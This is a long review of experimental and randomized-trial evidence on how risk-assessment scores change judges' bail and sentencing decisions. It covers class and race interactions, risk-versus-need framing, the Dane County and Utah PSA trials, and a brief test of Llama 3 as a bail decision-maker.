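Green and Chen argue that if a score changes how judges balance risk against liberty, it changes public policy without a vote. A court may adopt the score only to get better predictions and never find out that its judges have also become stricter with high-risk defendants. If the judges are no more aware of the change than the workers were, they can't correct for it or explain it. Green and Chen add that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans with higher measured risk, so giving risk more weight is likely to widen racial disparities.

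Defenders of risk scores sometimes argue that a score is only information, which a judge is free to disregard. Starr replies that courts provide scores because they want them to affect sentences. Defenders also argue that judges already predict risk, so a score only replaces a poor forecast with a better one. That answer is complete only if judges give the forecast the same weight once they see a score, and these experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

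A stronger reply is that the law already requires judges to consider risk, so giving it more weight may fit the law's purpose. Bail law requires judges to consider whether a defendant will return to court and avoid new offenses, and federal sentencing law directs them to protect the public from further crimes by the defendant. Starr notes that some supporters of scores openly hope for more emphasis on preventing reoffending. Also, no legislature chose the weight that judges give to risk when they don't see a score.

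This reply is most convincing for low-risk defendants at bail. In Green and Chen's model, unaided workers would detain about 6% of defendants they believed to have no risk, and seeing the score reduces this to 2%. Before trial there is nothing to punish, so the higher figure seems to serve no purpose of bail. The reply is less convincing for a defendant with an estimated risk of 60%. The law requires a judge to consider that risk, but it does not establish that 79 in 100 such defendants should be jailed instead of 70, especially since about 40 in 100 would commit no violation if the estimate is right.

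At sentencing, judges are also legally supposed to consider blame, and the same fact can raise an offender's risk while lowering their blame. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* points out that being young raises a person's score on any such instrument, although courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives more weight to risk will therefore tend to treat young people more harshly, even if the legislature never decided that their age should count against them.

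*Justice at Risk?* (2025) tested whether risk assessments affect verdicts, even though a defendant's risk should not be used to decide guilt. Participants read a criminal case with a low-risk assessment, a high-risk assessment or none. In the first experiment, the two assessments differed only in the final rating. The risk information had no significant effect on verdicts. But participants who read that the defendant was low risk found his claim of innocence more credible, and those who found it more credible were more likely to acquit.

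## Written cases given to judges: poverty, race, and risk versus need

Starr's law students punished a poor defendant more often than a wealthy one once they saw risk scores, but the poor defendant's score was also higher. In a 2020 experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, practicing judges read about a poor or an affluent defendant with the same risk information, so any difference in how they treated the two men had to come from the judges rather than the score.

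### The same score for a poor and an affluent man

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* describes a vignette experiment with 340 judges who had criminal sentencing experience. Each judge read one written case about a man convicted of a drug offense, then sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The researchers chose a case that could lead to either probation or incarceration, and adapted the details to local courts.

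Skeem and colleagues randomly varied the man's class and whether the report included risk assessment information. He was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. The risk information, when included, rated him a moderate-to-high risk. Skeem and colleagues tentatively expected the man's class to affect sentences, but they did not expect the risk information to change that effect.

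The table shows the probability of a jail or prison sentence in each of the four versions, with differences in percentage points. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the article at length.

| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant | Poor minus affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 |
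| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 |
| Change | +15.4 | −15.1 | +30.5 |

The average probability of incarceration for the two men was about 53% with or without the risk information. A court that tracked only its overall incarceration rate would have missed that the gap between the two defendants had moved by 30.5 points and changed direction. The result held when the researchers accounted for each judge's sex, race, political orientation and jurisdiction.

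With about 85 judges per version, the true shift in the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. The evidence for the size and direction of the gap in each separate comparison is weaker. By the same rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 13.7 points about 7% of the time, so judges without risk information may not really have been more lenient toward the poor man.

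### Blame, danger or a stereotype

Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that poverty can affect a sentence in two opposite ways. A judge may see a poor man's crime as partly the product of his disadvantages, and so blame him less than an affluent man. But the judge may also think the poor man is more likely to reoffend. On this account, judges without risk information thought mainly about blame, while the risk information prompted other judges to think about danger.

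A simple formula shows how this could work. Let *w* be the weight a judge gives to danger:

pull toward incarceration = (1 − w) × blame + w × danger

Suppose a judge rates the poor man 40 for blame and 70 for danger, and the affluent man 60 for blame and 40 for danger. If *w*, the weight on danger, is 0.2, the poor man's total is 46 and the affluent man's is 56. If *w* rises to 0.7, the totals are 61 and 46, so the order reverses even though the judge's ratings haven't changed.

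However, both men had the same risk rating. If the judge had accepted it and put both at 60 for danger, the affluent man's total would have been higher at any weight on risk below 1, because he is more to blame. Giving more weight to risk therefore can't produce the reversal by itself. The judges must also have still believed that the poor man was more dangerous, despite the identical ratings.

Skeem and colleagues likewise suggest that the risk information may have activated stereotypes, so that judges took the same score to mean a much higher risk for the poor man. That would be a disparate interaction by class instead of race. The judges could also have double-counted the man's poor education by treating it as a further reason to worry when the rating already reflected it.

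All of this is inferred from the punishments the judges chose after reading a case. The article says only that poverty "perhaps" lowered perceived blame in one condition and raised perceived risk in the other. A direct test could use Green and Chen's design and ask separate groups of judges to rate the man's blame and his risk in each of the four versions.

One experiment with judges did measure blame. *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) analyzed the responses of 139 judges, nearly all of them American, who read about Steve, an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to a theft of less than $5,000. Half the versions gave him many risk factors, such as truancy, drug use and a suspected gang affiliation, and half gave him few. Some of the judges also read that a well-supported risk assessment tool had rated him high or low risk, matching the description. The judges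 then rated ten statements about him from 0 to 5, including whether he deserved a harsher penalty than others who had committed similar crimes and whether he could be rehabilitated.

The description of Steve made a large difference. Agreement that he would probably be a lifelong criminal averaged 2.47 when he had many risk factors and 0.53 when he had few. Agreement that he deserved a harsher penalty averaged 2.00 with many risk factors and 0.86 with few. The tool's rating had no significant effect on any of the ten statements. The risk information in *Justice at Risk?* also did not significantly change people's verdicts or how they evaluated the evidence of guilt.

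These results fit the assumption that a risk rating affects the decision without changing judgments of blame, but they are limited evidence for it. Steve's rating repeated what the description had already made obvious, the sample was too small to detect modest effects, and Jonnson and Viljoen did not vary his class. Nobody has shown that judges consider a poor defendant more dangerous than an affluent one with the same score, and the explanation depends most on that step.

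There is better evidence that judges respond to a consideration when they read about it. In *Nudges for Judges* (2022), Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues asked 87 Minnesota judges to sentence a fictional defendant for aggravated robbery. Half of the judges also read about plausible negative consequences of incarceration, and they imposed shorter prison terms than the others. Judges presumably know that prison has such consequences, so part of the effect may have come from the reminder, although some of the details could have been new to them.

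It is not known whether the reversal would appear in other cases. Skeem and colleagues point out that drug crime may be more closely tied to stereotypes about poverty than other offenses are. Judges also have less room to consider class when the law or the gravity of the crime nearly settles the sentence. The experiment tested only one level of risk. A low rating might help both men, or mainly the affluent man if judges find it hard to believe about the poor one. The experiment also used only one man of each class, so something particular to laborers or computer technicians could have contributed to the result.

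### Six Pennsylvania offenders

*Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier experiment that did ask court professionals how dangerous they thought each offender was, before and after they saw a score. The experiment was run because the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing wanted to know how to present the risk instrument that a 2010 state law required it to adopt. The instrument assigned up to 14 points based on eight facts, including age, gender, county, the gravity of the offense and several counts of earlier arrests. The commission later removed county.

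In the summer of 2013, Ruback and colleagues emailed about 1,000 people who worked in the criminal courts of four counties. The 200 who completed the survey included 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors and 30 public defenders, but only 24 judges. Ruback and colleagues report the results for all respondents together, so the results are mainly evidence about people who advise judges or argue before them.

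Participants read one-page summaries of six real cases. After each one, they estimated the chance that police would arrest the offender again within three years, choosing from ten bands such as 30% to 40%. They then saw the offender's score and the rearrest rate for people with that score, made a second estimate and proposed a sentence.

The researchers presented the score in three ways. One group saw only the total. A second group also saw the points the offender had received for particular facts, and a third group saw both the points received and the points possible for all eight facts. In each group, some people saw the rearrest rates in a bar graph and others in a table.

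The next table gives the main results. Influence here measures the move from the first estimate toward the rearrest rate. A dash marks the two cases in which the average estimate moved away from the rearrest rate by a small, statistically insignificant amount.

| Case | Score | Rearrest rate for that score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Influence | Would incarcerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
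| Burglary 1 | 10 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% | – | 78% |
| Burglary 2 | 7 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 0.15 | 53% |
| Theft 1 | 4 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 0.39 | 28% |
| Theft 2 | 10 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% | – | 76% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 5 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 0.21 | 34% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 4 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% | 0.36 | 29% |

Participants used the score sparingly, changing 45% of their estimates, and 13% of participants changed none of the six. In the four cases with a significant change, the score's influence ranged from 0.15 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.61 among the online workers in Green and Chen's 2018 experiment. The comparison is loose because Green and Chen compared different people with and without the score. Still, Ruback and colleagues plausibly suggest that professionals might give a score less weight because they trust their own expertise more and because they could see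 that the summaries already contained the facts behind the score.

Even after participants saw the score, their average estimate was above the rearrest rate in all six cases. Those estimates could still be right, because the six offenders may well be riskier than others with the same score. The researchers took the cases from full pre-sentence investigations, which Pennsylvania conducts for only about a quarter of criminal cases, and all six offenders had gone to state prison.

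The amount of detail about the score made no significant difference to the estimates. Using a graph instead of a table made a difference only for the two burglaries, and the effects went in opposite directions, which looks like chance. Participants clearly preferred the full breakdown with a graph, but a court that asked its staff which format they liked would learn little about which format changes their judgments.

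Ruback and colleagues also tentatively suggested that risk information does not necessarily make sentences harsher, because all six offenders had actually gone to prison, while only 28% to 78% of participants would have incarcerated them. The comparison can't support this because participants proposed sentences only after seeing the score, so the study has no sentences made without a score to compare these with. The judges in the original cases had also met the offenders and read reports of 14 to 31 pages, while participants read a one-page summary.

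The share of participants who would incarcerate the offender follows the score almost perfectly, with 28% and 29% for the two offenders who scored 4 and 78% and 76% for the two who scored 10. It follows participants' own estimates of the risk of rearrest less closely. They thought the second drug dealer was much more likely to be arrested again than the first thief, but were no more inclined to incarcerate him. Perhaps they deferred to the score more when sentencing than when estimating risk. However, the gravity of the offense and the offender's record affect both the score and Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, so the pattern might have been the same if no one had seen a score.

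### A boy's risk level and his race

The Pennsylvania summaries mentioned each offender's race, but each described a single real person, so no one could tell what would have happened if that person had been of another race. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) varied race directly. They recruited juvenile court workers between December 2020 and June 2021 and analyzed answers from 309 of them, from 26 states. About 79% were probation officers, who advise judges on what to do with a young person, and 15% were judges or magistrates.

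Participants read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The description gave his race as Black or white and his risk level as low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime in the next year. They then read about his family, schooling and mental health, and learned that he had violated his probation by testing positive for marijuana. Finally, they said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend this to a judge.

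The average estimate rose with the risk label, from 17% for low risk to 37% for moderate, 51% for high and 55% for very high. But participants interpreted the same label very differently. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 50% for a low-risk Michael and from 0% to about 90% for the two highest levels. Some may not have known what their own tools measure, since 18 of the 33 participants who said that local reports gave a percentage worked in states whose tools have no such figures.

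When McPhee and colleagues asked about a typical youth at each risk level, probation staff tended to give higher estimates than judges. On average, probation staff put the chance of a violent offense by a high-risk youth at 44%, compared with 38% among judges. A probation officer who writes "high risk" in a report may therefore have a higher probability in mind than the judge who reads it.

The risk level had little effect on what participants would do with Michael, and the type of sanction did not differ significantly. On average they put the chance of revoking his probation at 10.5%, and most preferred some combination of treatment, testing and warnings. A positive marijuana test was probably too minor a violation to reveal much about the effect of risk level, because hardly anyone wanted to remove him from home at any level.

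McPhee and colleagues nonetheless found a statistical path from the label to placement. Each step up in risk level raised the estimated chance of a new crime by 18.5 percentage points. Each additional point in that estimate went with a rise of 0.19 points in the likelihood of placement. Multiplying the two gives

18.5 × 0.19 ≈ 3.5 points per risk level

Apart from this path, a higher label was associated with a decrease of 1.5 points, which was not significant. The two parts add up to an increase of about 2 points per level. (The article also gives the decrease of 1.5 as the total effect, which seems to be an error.)

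Only the first link in this chain is experimental, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the estimates. People who expect the worst of every young offender may also be more willing to send any of them away, so the estimates and decisions could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

### Whether race changed the use of the label

McPhee and colleagues predicted that the risk level would matter more when Michael was white, because bias might override the label when he was Black. The path from label to placement was 4.0 points per level for white youths and 3.5 for Black youths, which was not a significant difference. Recommended sanctions did not differ significantly by race either.

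Participants thought the white Michael somewhat more likely to commit another crime than the Black Michael, with average estimates of 41% and 36% (p = 0.042). This is the opposite of the usual worry about racial bias. McPhee and colleagues conclude from it that race played a role in how people interpreted risk levels, but the difference is in average estimates across all the levels. A disparate interaction would require the risk label to affect estimates differently for the two boys.

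This is the closest test of a disparate interaction among court professionals, but it has a serious weakness. The researchers excluded 221 people, about four in ten participants, for failing questions that checked whether they had read the case carefully. The most common errors were about Michael's race and his risk level, the two facts the experiment varied. Participants got his race wrong more often when the case described him as Black than when it described him as white.

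The remaining participants in the Black group were therefore unusually attentive to race, and such people may be especially careful not to appear prejudiced. Excluding more people from one group than from another after random assignment can hide a real difference or create a false one. The sample was also smaller than the 386 participants McPhee and colleagues had calculated they needed to detect a small effect. Green and Chen found a racial difference in the score's influence of only a point or two in a typical estimate, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed a difference that small.

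### When the same fact is a risk or a need

Participants could see Michael's marijuana use as a sign of future trouble or as a problem to treat, and most chose treatment. *Enhancing Rehabilitation Practices*, a paper on a German treatment program for sexual offenders, lists substance abuse among eight main risk factors. Substance abuse is also a need, because treatment can reduce it. Criminal history is on the list too, but treatment can't change it.

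Many probation services follow a model in which risk and need are compatible. As Jonnson and Viljoen describe it, the model directs intensive programs to high-risk people, who benefit most from them, and keeps low-risk people out of custody. But a judge who mainly wants to protect the public may treat an addiction purely as a risk, particularly if the report presents it as part of a risk score.

The clearest way to test this would be to give judges the same case and the same number, but call the number a "risk score" for half of them and a "need score" for the other half. Few such tests exist. The closest experiments with judges change more than the label, or concern decisions other than a criminal sentence.

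One of them is the experiment about Steve, in which the judges recommended both a placement and a program.

| Share of judges recommending | Many risk factors, no tool | Many risk factors, tool says high risk | Few risk factors, no tool | Few risk factors, tool says low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody or another residential placement | 48.8% | 56.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| An intensive program | 78.6% | 96.0% | 16.1% | 12.1% |

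Jonnson and Viljoen conclude that the tool's rating did not affect placement but led judges to recommend more intensive programs for the high-risk Steve. If so, judges took a high-risk label mainly as a reason to recommend treatment. But the evidence is weak. The percentages for programs correspond to 24 of 25 judges with the tool and 33 of 42 without it, so the difference is about four judges in the smaller group. The test of whether the tool's effect depended on Steve's risk level fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

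The judges who saw the high-risk rating also agreed more with one another about programs. Jonnson and Viljoen count this as a gain in consistency, which is a benefit if similar offenders get similar programs. But when 96% of judges choose an intensive program, few are left to disagree, so the greater agreement may mostly result from more judges choosing intensive programs.

Two other experiments varied what judges heard from an expert about the danger a person posed. In the dissertation *The impact of differential forms of risk communication on judicial decision-making*, Dolores gave judges hypothetical cases and asked them whether to release the defendant into the community. Judges who received the defendant's risk factors and ways to manage them were more likely to discharge the defendant than judges who received a prediction. The severity of the possible consequences did not affect their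 decisions. Dolores's adviser, Redding, published an article with nearly the same title in 2009.

In a larger experiment, *Communicating violence risk*, 403 judges ruled on the civil commitment of a person who might be violent. Each judge read one of ten versions of the case, which combined two levels of risk with five kinds of message. Three were predictions, expressed as a category, a probability or a frequency. The fourth described the person's risk, and the fifth explained how to manage it. Judges who read predictions made stricter rulings than those who read the other messages, although judges considered prediction, description and management advice equally useful as evidence. The form of the prediction did not significantly affect how strict the rulings were.

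These results suggest that judges are harsher when an expert predicts violence than when the expert explains what contributes to the risk. They are also the best available evidence that presenting a problem as a need would lead to milder decisions. However, a message about management differs in more than wording. The judge also learns from it that someone has a plan, and could reasonably release a person with a plan and detain one without. The plan can't fully explain the results of the larger experiment, because predictions also led to stricter rulings than descriptions did, but predictions and descriptions contain different information too.

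Civil commitment also differs from sentencing in that it is not meant to punish and usually confines people in places that offer treatment. A need for treatment could therefore be a reason to commit someone, whereas at sentencing it could be a reason to choose a clinic over a prison.

Even at sentencing, a need can favor a longer term. In *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing*, the participants who gave longer sentences with rehabilitation in mind had read that the sentence should last as long as it would take to rehabilitate the man in a secure hospital. Someone who reasons this way will choose a longer term for a person whose problems seem harder to treat. The effect of the word "need" on punishment may therefore depend on whether the judge can place the person in treatment outside custody.

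Some older experiments changed only the wording of the same information, though they concerned probabilities instead of needs. Ruback and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Scurich and John in which people were more willing to commit someone described as 26% likely to be violent than someone described as 74% likely to be nonviolent. They also cite research from 2000 in which "1 in 10" seemed riskier than "10 percent". Some release matrices now label scores with the chance of success, such as Boone County's "70% Likely Arrest-Free". If judges react like the people in the 2011 study, that wording should lead to somewhat milder decisions than "30% likely to be arrested" would.

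### From the written case to the courtroom

Researchers can rarely tell from court files alone whether a defendant's class or race changed how a judge read a risk score, because defendants who differ in these ways usually also differ in their charges, records and lawyers. Written cases avoid this problem.

However, the judges who take part may not be typical. About 9% of the judges Jonnson and Viljoen invited responded, and the response rate in *Communicating violence risk* was 18%. Judges with strong views about risk scores, in either direction, may be the most likely to respond. Random assignment keeps the comparison between versions fair among those who respond, but judges who did not respond might react differently.

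Researchers who use vignettes also show judges the score and expect them to read it, whereas judges in court may give it little attention. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) is about judges' resistance to a risk instrument for predicting reoffending. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of scores in pretrial decisions. Relying on a score that seems to misrepresent a defendant's risk can undermine a judge's standing. A judge who sentences a fictional laborer in an online survey has no such worry, because no defendant, victim or appeal court can object.

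Because the laborer is fictional, nobody can check whether the judges who saw the risk information were right to choose incarceration more often. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomized trial in a working court, where researchers can at least observe how the people judges released behaved.

It is also hard to estimate from these experiments how large an effect would be in a courtroom. Skeem and colleagues think that class and risk information probably matter less when a judge has a full file and meets the people involved. They chose a case on the border between probation and incarceration because class was most likely to make a difference there. If one case in five is as finely balanced as theirs, and risk information has no effect on the gap between poor and affluent defendants in the rest, a shift of 30.5 points in the balanced cases would average out to about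 6 points across all cases. That would still affect many people in a busy court, but a researcher would need thousands of sentencing decisions to detect it reliably.

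## Trials in working courts: judges randomly given or denied the score

To learn how a risk score affects real defendants, researchers have to persuade a court to show it to judges in some cases and withhold it in others. Experiments on bail in working courts are older than today's scores. Imai and colleagues cite the Manhattan Bail Project (Ares, Rankin and Sturz, 1963) and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment (Goldkamp and Gottfredson, 1984 and 1985), which both concerned the effect of bail guidelines on judges' decisions. As far as Imai and colleagues know, the trial that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017 was the first to randomize judges' access to an algorithmic risk score.

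### The Dane County trial

Dane County includes Madison, the state capital, and had about 542,000 residents in 2018. Its Community Justice Council turned to the PSA partly out of concern about racial disparities. The trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), mentions campaigners who claimed in 2017 that 48% of people in the county's jail were Black, compared with 5% or 6% of its residents.

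The county made several other changes around the time it introduced the PSA. Ten months earlier, a new local rule had shortened the time between booking and the first hearing. Officials also expanded text-message reminders of court dates, tested fewer people for drugs and issued more citations in place of arrests. Because the trial was randomized, these changes affected both groups of cases.

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, who act as judges at first hearings, made the decisions. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The trial covered only people still in jail at their first hearing, because many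 people arrested for misdemeanors could pay a standard amount and leave before then. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer could also see any printout the commissioner received, so the measured effect includes any change in what the lawyers argued.

Imai and colleagues analyzed the first year of cases, limited to each person's first arrest. Commissioners released 705 of 943 defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and 705 of 948 when they did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a second analysis of nearly the same data, includes the recommendation for each case and shows that changes in opposite directions canceled out in the total. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, commissioners imposed cash bail in 11% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 15% if they did not. When it recommended cash bail, they imposed it in 52% of cases if they saw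 the recommendation and 43% if they did not.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the PSA led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. In their counts, the change for women came almost entirely from non-white women, of whom 17 of 81 were given cash bail without the PSA and 6 of 73 with it. Among white women, the share was about 21% either way. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for non-white women about 2% of the time, and with four combinations of race and sex to compare, one such result is not very surprising.

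Greiner and colleagues found a clearer change in consistency. Bail types and amounts varied less in cases with a printout than in cases without one.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial with two years of follow-up. It confirms that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. The table shows their decisions for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6.

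| Decision | PSA withheld | PSA shown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 58% | 45% | −13 |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% | +11 |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% | +2 |

The first two differences were statistically significant. At the low end of the scale, commissioners tended to become more lenient instead.

None of this had a detectable effect on what happened afterwards. Across all cases, not just those with a score of 5, 27% of defendants were arrested again when the PSA was withheld and 28% when it was shown. Missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Jail time may have stayed the same because most of the extra cash bail at high scores was for small amounts, which some defendants could pay, and because decisions at low scores shifted the other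 way.

### Why defendants' conduct stayed the same

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. The share of people who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest missed-court scores to the highest, and the results for new arrests were similar. A commissioner who follows a score that barely separates risky from safe defendants will not prevent many missed court dates or new arrests.

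That would be a local failure, since the same tool did better in New Mexico. The Dane County comparison may also understate how well the scores predict, because it includes everyone who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. People with high scores may have spent fewer days free because their bail was higher, which would have given them fewer chances to miss a court date.

The other explanation is that bail itself seldom changes what people do. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants were "deterrable". These defendants would, for example, be arrested again if released without cash bail but not if given a low cash bail. The rest would behave the same way under either decision. By this definition, the 5% should also include people who stay out of trouble only because they cannot pay and remain in jail.

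For every 1,000 defendants with a score of 5, showing the PSA moved about 130 from release without cash bail to some form of cash bail. If this prevented a new arrest for 5% of those 130, there would be six or seven fewer arrests per 1,000 defendants, a drop of less than one percentage point. The effect across the whole trial would be smaller, because most defendants had other scores and some of them received milder decisions.

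If the PSA predicts badly, a better tool might reduce new arrests. If instead bail rarely affects conduct, no tool for setting bail can reduce them much. The county could then require cash bail from fewer people without many additional arrests, and it would not need a risk score to do so.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect on new arrests. The 1,891 first arrests in the early analyses made up around 40% of the enrolled cases, so the total was nearly 5,000. With that many cases, the margin of error for the difference in new arrests is about 2.5 percentage points either way. The observed increase of one point is therefore compatible with anything from a decrease of 1.5 points to an increase of 3.5. When Danser and colleagues write that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, they claim more than their data support. The calculation above allows a reduction of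 at most 0.65 points, even if every defendant had a score of 5, and a trial would need roughly 150,000 cases to detect a reduction of that size reliably.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Even if new arrests stay the same overall, commissioners may be making better decisions about individuals. For example, they could produce fewer false positives, meaning people given cash bail who would not have been arrested again if released without it. Researchers need to count false positives to measure this.

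Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can't directly observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Some defendants pay and go free with money at stake, and others stay in jail. Comparing them with people released without cash bail doesn't solve the problem, because the commissioner chose who went into each group, often for reasons missing from the records.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues get around this in the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) by showing that a randomized trial can reveal how much the number of false positives *changes*, even though the number itself remains unknown. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants without a score and another 1,000 with one. The table gives invented results.

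| Outcome | Score withheld | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no new arrest (true negatives) | 560 | 550 | −10 |
| Released without cash bail, new arrest (false negatives) | 190 | 175 | −15 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 275 | +25 |
| False positives, if 600 in each group would avoid arrest when released | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| False positives, if 700 would | 140 | 150 | +10 |
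| False positives, if 800 would | 240 | 250 | +10 |

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 people in each group would avoid a new arrest if the judge released them all without cash bail. But because chance decided who went into which group, the number should be about the same in both. Each of these people is either released, and counted as a true negative, or given cash bail, and is then a false positive. If there are 10 fewer true negatives, there must be 10 more false positives, whatever the unknown total is:

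change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

In the example, for every 1,000 defendants, showing the score prevents 15 false negatives (releases that end in a new arrest) and creates 10 false positives (unnecessary cash bail), so the judge makes 5 fewer mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who considers a false positive twice as bad as a false negative would count 20 units of harm added and 15 removed, and would prefer to withhold the score.

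The method requires that the score affect defendants' conduct only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this would fail if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant then behaved differently. Release conditions may be a more serious problem in Dane County, because the printout also contained advice about supervision, and the analysis considers only the choice between cash bail and release without it. If commissioners who saw the printout monitored released defendants more closely, and monitoring affected the defendants' conduct, the number who would avoid arrest would differ between the two groups.

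Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the 1,891 first arrests. Showing judges the PSA did not significantly change false positives, false negatives or total mistakes, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. They also found no significant improvement for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants.

Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, which give a sense of the size of the effect for new arrests. False negatives were 211 of 943 cases without the PSA and 202 of 948 with it, a decrease of 1.1 percentage points. True negatives rose from 494 to 503, so false positives must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Mistakes of both kinds together fell by about 1.7 points, but by a rough calculation the margin of error is 7 points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates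 as relatively precise, and they also adjusted for defendants' records, which should narrow the margin somewhat. Even so, these data could not rule out a benefit or a harm large enough to matter to a court.

### The commissioner against the formula

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the PSA's recommendation. No group in the trial was handled this way, but every defendant had a recommendation, so only the cases where it differed from the commissioner's decision matter for the comparison.

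Suppose that out of 1,000 defendants, the PSA recommends cash bail for 200 whom the commissioner released without it, and release without cash bail for 90 on whom the commissioner imposed it. Of the 200, 140 had no new arrest, so following the PSA would have turned 140 correct decisions into false positives and avoided 60 false negatives. Nobody knows how many of the 90 would have been arrested if released, but researchers can work out the two extremes. If none would have been, following the PSA would have removed 90 false positives. If all would have been, it would have added 90 false negatives.

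False positives would therefore rise by between 50 and 140. False negatives could fall by up to 60 or rise by up to 30, and total mistakes could fall by up to 10 or rise by up to 170. In this example, the formula definitely imposes more unnecessary cash bail, but the data are not enough to determine whether it makes more mistakes overall.

In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. Following the recommendations would have produced substantially more false positives, with no clear reduction in false negatives. For non-white defendants, it would also have produced significantly more total mistakes about new arrests than commissioners made without the PSA.

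Ben-Michael and colleagues then calculated how bad a false positive must be, relative to a false negative, before the data clearly favor the commissioner. The threshold was 1.78 times as bad for new arrests, 1.63 times for missed court dates, and only 0.35 times for new violent arrests. The last figure is low because so few people had a new violent arrest that, judged by that outcome, almost all the additional cash bail would have been unnecessary. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not clearly favor the PSA at any ratio they tried, from one hundredth to one hundred. They summarize this as a preference for the commissioner when the two mistakes are about equally bad. That slightly overstates the case for the commissioner, since for new arrests a false positive has to be nearly twice as bad.

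The poor result for the recommendations does not fully apply to the scores, because the recommendations also depended on the thresholds in Dane County's Decision Making Framework. Local officials could have set those thresholds higher, and the same scores would then have led to fewer recommendations of cash bail and so to fewer false positives.

The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. The best simple rule they found was to show it only when the violence flag was on and both other scores were fairly high. This rule would reduce mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

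The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, gave it twelve facts about each defendant from the information used for the PSA, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release and explain its choice. Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioners and would have produced substantially more false positives in every group of defendants, again without a clear reduction in false negatives.

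This test used one model and one prompt, and it is weak evidence about newer models. Llama 3 also had less information than the commissioners, who read the police account of the arrest and heard from lawyers. The prompt's instruction was to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high", with no definition of that phrase and no figure for the usual rate of new arrests. A model that overestimated how often defendants are arrested again would have been too harsh for that reason alone.

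### The Utah trial

Researchers from the same group ran a second trial in four Utah counties (Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan). They randomized defendants instead of cases, so if someone was arrested three times, judges would see the PSA every time or never. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,855 people, counting only each person's first arrest during the study.

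Utah judges make the first decision about release without a hearing. They log in to an online system and read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and they can search for the person's criminal history. No lawyer argues and the defendant is not present, so defendants were very unlikely to learn whether the judge had seen a score. The trial left out some people with records from other states because the software could not read those records to calculate the PSA.

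Judges in Utah were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They imposed cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. Among only the cases with a release recommendation, the rate fell from about 80% to about 72%. The next table compares the Utah results with those from the first year in Dane County, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

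| Share of cases | Dane County, PSA withheld | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA withheld | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

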